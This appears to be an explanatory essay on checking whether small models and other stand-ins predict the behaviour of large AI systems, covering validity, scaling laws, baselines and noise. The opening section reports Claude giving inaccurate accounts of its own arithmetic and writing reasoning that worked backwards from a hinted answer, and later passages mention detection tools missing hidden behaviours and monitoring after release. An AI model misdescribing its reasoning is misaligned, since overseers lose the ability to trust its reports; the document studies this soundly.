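A model can report its answer accurately and still misdescribe how it found it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had actually combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separately calculated last digit.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing it. Its account is therefore a plausible general story, with no sign of deception. The account also correctly describes a method that gives 95, so checking the arithmetic could not have revealed that the model used a different one.

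The error would matter to someone who used the explanation to predict mistakes. Forgetting to carry makes an answer too low, and only in sums that need a carry, whereas a poor estimate of the total could make the answer too high or too low in any sum.

Written reasoning sometimes has the same fault. Anthropic found that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal states included the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it worked backwards and wrote steps that led there. The missing trace is weaker evidence of the fault than the backward reasoning, because the researchers' tools capture only part of the computation, even for short prompts.

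## How should a claimed match be tested?

A claim that a toy model matches a large system needs an independent check, because a plausible claim can still be wrong. For example, Claude's explanation of how it adds two numbers sounded correct, and researchers found the error only by measuring what happened inside the model. König and colleagues offer a framework for planning such a check, adapted from methods for studying cause and effect in the social sciences.

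### The effect a researcher wants to know

Suppose a developer wants to know whether adding mathematical texts to the pretraining data would raise a 90-billion-parameter model's score on a reasoning test. The ideal experiment is to train many models of that size with the extra texts and many without them, then compare the average scores. König and colleagues write the difference as

τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ]

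ψ is the training recipe, meaning everything the developer controls, such as the architecture, data and settings. The treatment *a* is the change to the recipe, ∅ means no change, and *y* is the outcome, here the test score. E is the average over repeated training runs. If the models would average 62 points with the extra texts and 58 without them, the treatment effect τ is 4 points.

Almost nobody has the resources for this experiment, so researchers run one that needs fewer. König and colleagues distinguish four kinds of validity that this substitute might lack. Statistical validity means that the estimate is reliable despite noise and a limited number of runs. Internal validity means that the treatment caused the difference. If the models with the extra texts also trained for longer, for example, the longer training may explain the 4 points. External validity means that the result also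 holds for the target recipe. Construct validity means that both the treatment and the outcome represent what they are meant to represent.

Which kind is most at risk depends on what the researcher replaces.

| Replaced part | Example | What must hold | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training 1 billion parameters instead of 90 billion | τ(*a*, *y*; ψ′) = τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) | External validity |
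| Treatment | Fine-tuning a finished model on mathematics instead of pretraining with it | τ(*a′*, *y*; ψ) = τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) | Construct validity |
| Outcome | Measuring loss instead of the test score | τ(*a*, *y′*; ψ) = τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) | Construct validity |

These equalities apply to claims about a value, while a claim about direction requires only that the effect have the same sign in both systems. A scaling law also allows the effect to change with model size, as long as it changes predictably. Loss and test scores have different units, so a researcher who replaces one with the other needs a formula to convert between them.

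König and colleagues stress that experiments on small models alone cannot show that a result holds at a larger size. Suppose the extra texts add 4 points at 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. The effect may still be 4 points at 90 billion, or it may disappear above 10 billion, perhaps because larger models learn enough mathematics from the rest of their data. The three results fit both possibilities, and more runs at the same sizes would not favour either. Researchers need to test a larger model or have other grounds for expecting the trend to continue, such as a theory that explains it or a long record of similar predictions that came true. Such a record exists for pretraining loss but not for many other outcomes.

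### Planning the test

Together with methods from other studies, the framework suggests a procedure:

1. State the exact claim.
2. List the differences between the stand-in and the target that could make it false.
3. Write down the predictions and what would count as failure.
4. Change one difference at a time, through intermediate cases.
5. Measure some cases in the target.
6. Compare the predictions with a baseline that ignores the stand-in.
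7. Report where the match ends.

The claim needs to be exact because the same experiments can support one conclusion and not another. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used small models to study where to place a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a manageable range. This question once took the field years to settle. They found that placing the layers before each main computation works better as models grow, but they warn that forecasting a large model's exact loss from small ones compounds small errors.

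A list of differences helps explain failures as well as successes. Earlier researchers had found scaling laws unreliable in models below 100 million parameters and concluded that they needed larger models. Lourie and colleagues found that the main problem was poor tuning of the training settings, which affects small models more. Of randomly chosen settings, 7.9% brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best possible loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. Trying four random settings therefore gives about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law when they tried four settings per model size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256.

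Researchers should fix their predictions in advance because they could otherwise choose whichever measure makes the stand-in look best. *About Delphi* describes a preregistered forecast from Marin, a project that trains language models in the open. The forecast used a three-hundredth of the final training run's compute and predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%. How large an error counts as a failure should depend on the decision the forecast will inform. For a loss of 2.5, an error of 0.2% is 0.005, which is small enough for deciding whether to train the model but too large for choosing between two recipes whose losses differ by 0.003.

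### Intermediate cases

If a toy model differs from its target in several ways, a failed match does not show which difference caused the failure. Liu gives an example from research on diffusion models, a type of image generator. One such model behaved surprisingly when trained on small photographs, and a student saw the same behaviour in a toy version with a simple network and two-dimensional data. It was unclear whether the cause was the same. Liu's solution was an intermediate case that kept the complex network but reduced the data to ten images, one for each class of photograph. Because this case differs from the toy in both network and data, a further case with the simple network and the ten images would separate their effects.

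Wang and colleagues took a similar approach when they proposed ranking datasets by training small models at a tiny learning rate. Such runs differ from the target in both size and tuning, so they tested each difference separately. To test tuning, they compared runs at the tiny rate with fully tuned runs of the same small model. To test size, they compared a small model with a larger one, both trained at tiny rates. The datasets ranked similarly in each comparison, so neither difference alone seemed to change the ranking much.

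Changing one thing at a time can miss differences that matter only in combination. A result might hold in a larger network and after longer training, but fail in a larger network that trains for longer. Testing every combination of five differences takes 32 experiments, whereas testing the toy model and each difference separately takes six. A reasonable compromise is to add a seventh experiment that combines all five differences at the largest size the researchers can run.

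Intermediate sizes can also reveal a crossover, in which one option overtakes another as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues saw frequent crossovers between datasets but had difficulty distinguishing real ones from noise. Lourie and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 67 to 134 million, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. Had they used the largest models to choose between methods, good results on those models would have been weaker evidence that the chosen method works.

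### Target cases and baselines

Measuring a few cases in the target can justify relying on the stand-in for the rest, which is one way out of the extrapolator's circle. A developer with 100 possible training changes might test all of them in small models and ten in a large one. The ten should include some that did badly in the small models. Magnusson and colleagues note that developers have often validated their methods by training one large model with the winning option and finding that it performed well. This does not show whether a rejected option would have done better.

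Using existing large models is cheaper, but it puts internal validity at risk. König and colleagues point out that newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. The training data of newer models also seem to resemble benchmark tasks more closely, so the improvement may come from the data and would not then confirm that a new architecture works at scale.

Even an accurate prediction may owe nothing to the stand-in. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, account for this with a skill score, which for a single training run is

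skill = 1 − (error of the forecast)/(error of the baseline)

Forecasters saw the first 20% of real training runs and predicted the rest. Their skill was the fraction by which they reduced the error of a baseline that repeated the last value shown. If the loss is 3.0 at the 20% mark and 2.6 at the end, a forecast of 2.7 is wrong by 0.1 and the baseline is wrong by 0.4, so the skill is 0.75. A forecast that only matches the baseline has a skill of zero. The best language model had a skill of 0.66 on loss curves, but for individual runs by AI research agents, forecasts did not improve on the baseline.

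One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments shows that a stand-in can contain none of the necessary information. They trained pairs of models that differed in a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training. Picking the model that was ahead at that point identified the better one in 46% of the pairs. Two language models that read a description of the change ordered all 36 pairs correctly.

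Wang and colleagues, in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, had a language model rank 71 training changes in each of five small set-ups. For a baseline that ignored the stand-ins, they gave the model only descriptions of the set-up and the changes, and its rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.63 with the real results. Adding records of experiments in the other four set-ups raised this to 0.73. The records therefore added 0.10, and comparing 0.73 with zero would greatly overstate their contribution. A simple statistical method that used the same records reached only 0.36.

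Choices between two options need a baseline as well. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that picked the more successful of two ideas in language-processing research 64.4% of the time without running either experiment. If a small experiment picks the winner 65% of the time on similar pairs, it may not be worth running.

A report should also say where the match fails. In one of Wang and colleagues' five set-ups, the records improved the ranking but made the predicted effect sizes less accurate. In that set-up, a developer could use the records to choose which changes to try, but not to estimate how much each would help. Zhao and colleagues likewise tested their forecasters on runs that members of the public had logged sparsely, and the skill of one of the best models fell to 0.31.

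### An example with five training changes

Suppose a developer ranks five training changes in a small system and then in the target.

| Training change | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in the small system | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank in the target | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

If *d* is the difference between a change's two ranks and *n* is the number of changes, the rank correlation is

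1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8

The systems also agree on the order of 8 of the 10 pairs, all except A and B, and D and E. A match this close could arise by chance, because there are only 120 ways to order five changes. Eight of them, or about 7%, have a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with the small system's order. These are the identical order, four orders that swap one pair of neighbours, and three that swap two separate pairs of neighbours. If the developer counts pairs instead, 14 of the 120 orders, or about 12%, agree with the small system on at least 8 pairs.

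The result also supports some claims and refutes others. The small system did not rank the best change, B, first. Its top two changes were the best two, although a random order would produce that result one time in ten. A developer who had not chosen a claim beforehand could report whichever one succeeded, and could choose among measures in the same way. If the developer ranked the changes by five measures in the small system that were unrelated to each other and to the target, at least one would still reach 0.8 about 29% of the time.

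More cases make luck a less plausible explanation.

| Result by chance | 5 changes | 10 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of at least 0.8 | 6.7% | Less than 0.5% |
| At least 80% of pairs in the same order | 11.7% | 0.8% |

The additional changes need to differ substantially, because ten slightly different learning rates are closer to one case than to ten. For this reason, Wang and colleagues removed from the records near-duplicates of the changes they were testing. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) presents a way to use preliminary experiments to estimate how many experiments a study needs for its results to generalise. Researchers need more experiments if they want more confidence, and fewer if they accept a looser definition of similar results. In the paper's example with language models, the estimate applies to tasks drawn at random from the same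 pool, so it would not cover a new kind of task.

Adding a baseline could change the conclusion more than adding cases would. Suppose an experienced colleague ranked the changes B, A, C, D, E without seeing any results. This order has a rank correlation of 0.9 with the target, so the developer would have done better to skip the small experiments. If the colleague's ranking had a correlation of only 0.2, the small system would look much more useful, although five changes would still be too few to justify confidence.

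The developer also needs to know how reliable the target's ranking is. Magnusson and colleagues found that the scores of identical 1-billion-parameter models trained from different random starts could have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. Suppose the target has that much noise, A is really one point better than B, D is one point better than E, and all the other gaps are large. With one run per change, the target would put each close pair in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Even a small system that ranked the true effects perfectly would then have an average rank correlation with the target of only about 0.93, which is the noise ceiling. That perfect system would produce exactly the result in the table about 13% of the time, so the developer cannot tell whether the small system was wrong about either pair. Averaging three runs per change, as Magnusson and colleagues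 did for their largest models, would reduce the 36% error rate to about 27%.

Noise limits forecasts of values in the same way. Heineman and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one science test varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points near the end of training. A forecast that comes within 0.1 points of the final score on such a test is partly lucky.

### When nobody can test the target

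Some targets are too dangerous to test, some behaviours are too rare to observe in a practical test, and some systems do not exist yet. Researchers can still follow the steps that do not involve the target, but they have to limit their conclusions.

Researchers can make a weaker claim from a small model. If a detection tool misses a hidden behaviour in the small model, that shows the tool can fail, though not how often it would fail in a larger one. The possibility of failure may be enough reason to add another safeguard.

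Researchers can also look for a bound if they know in which direction the stand-in differs from the target. The aflatoxin research that Trott describes gave a possible lower bound. Security testers can aim for an upper bound by giving a simulated attacker more time, information and access than any real attacker would have. If the simulated attacker succeeds in 2% of attempts, real attackers should succeed no more often, as long as they are no more skilled and have no route that the simulation left out. The second condition is hard to check, for the same reason that poker programs have trouble with bets their designers omitted.

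When the large system does not exist yet, researchers can test their prediction method on existing models. They can use only the models available two years ago to predict how today's models behave, and measure how quickly the errors grow with the difference in size. The result may not hold for the next system if it uses a kind of training that neither generation had.

Monitoring after release can test a prediction, provided that the developer has decided beforehand what would count as failure. Suppose a developer predicts at most one harmful answer per 100,000 requests. If that is right, four or more will occur in the first 100,000 requests only about 2% of the time, so four would be a sensible point at which to stop and investigate. If the monitor catches only half of the harmful answers, the expected number caught is at most 0.5, so the threshold should be lower. Monitoring finds a failure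 only after it has happened, so it suits harms that are small or reversible. Releasing a system to a few users first reduces the damage, but those users may not make the requests that cause failures.

### Agreement among several stand-ins

Researchers who cannot test the target system often test several stand-ins. Agreement among the stand-ins is weaker evidence if they share a flaw, as the two macaque species used to test the drug TGN1412 did. AI model organisms built from the same original model may all lead researchers to the same wrong conclusion, and so may simulated offices in which the same language model plays every colleague.

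A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an effect is equally likely to exist or not exist in the target. Each stand-in shows the effect 90% of the time if it exists in the target and 30% of the time if it does not. If three independent stand-ins all show it, the odds that it exists rise by a factor of 0.9³/0.3³ = 27, and its probability rises from 50% to 96%. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance of a shared flaw that makes every stand-in show the effect regardless of the target. The factor becomes

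(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9³)/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³) ≈ 3.5

and the probability is only 78%. With ten stand-ins that all agree, it is even lower, at 71%. This happens because a real effect would fail to appear in one of the ten on average, so unanimous agreement begins to look more like the result of a flaw.

Philosophers have debated how far varied evidence avoids this problem. The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, show that it can fail however likely or unlikely the sources are to be unreliable. Such results depend on how one models an unreliable source. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that the thesis does better if unreliable sources are systematically biased than if they give random answers, though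 partial independence between sources complicates this result. AI stand-ins seem closer to the biased case, since a shared grader or data set would push results in one direction. *Variety of Evidence* (2020) defends the thesis using a different measure of variety and finds that the thesis holds in many of the paper's models.

Stand-ins can agree because they share a flaw, which is a good reason to choose ones with different weaknesses, but not to ignore agreement altogether. König and colleagues recommend using several research strategies in parallel where possible. The results of a controlled experiment on small models may not apply at scale, while researchers comparing released large models may mistake the effect of newer data for that of a new architecture. One flaw is unlikely to produce the same error in both. Combining the methods in a single chain of reasoning makes the conclusion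 less reliable, because every step must be correct. If a conclusion depends on three independent assumptions, each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only 51%.

Researchers can also look for a shared flaw directly by adding a control, a stand-in built the same way but without the supposed cause of the effect. If the control also shows the effect, something in the common design is probably producing it. If it doesn't, a flaw that affects every stand-in becomes much less likely, and in the example with three stand-ins the probability rises back towards 96%. The control cannot detect a flaw that appears only when the supposed cause is present, such as a grader that misreads one particular kind of answer.
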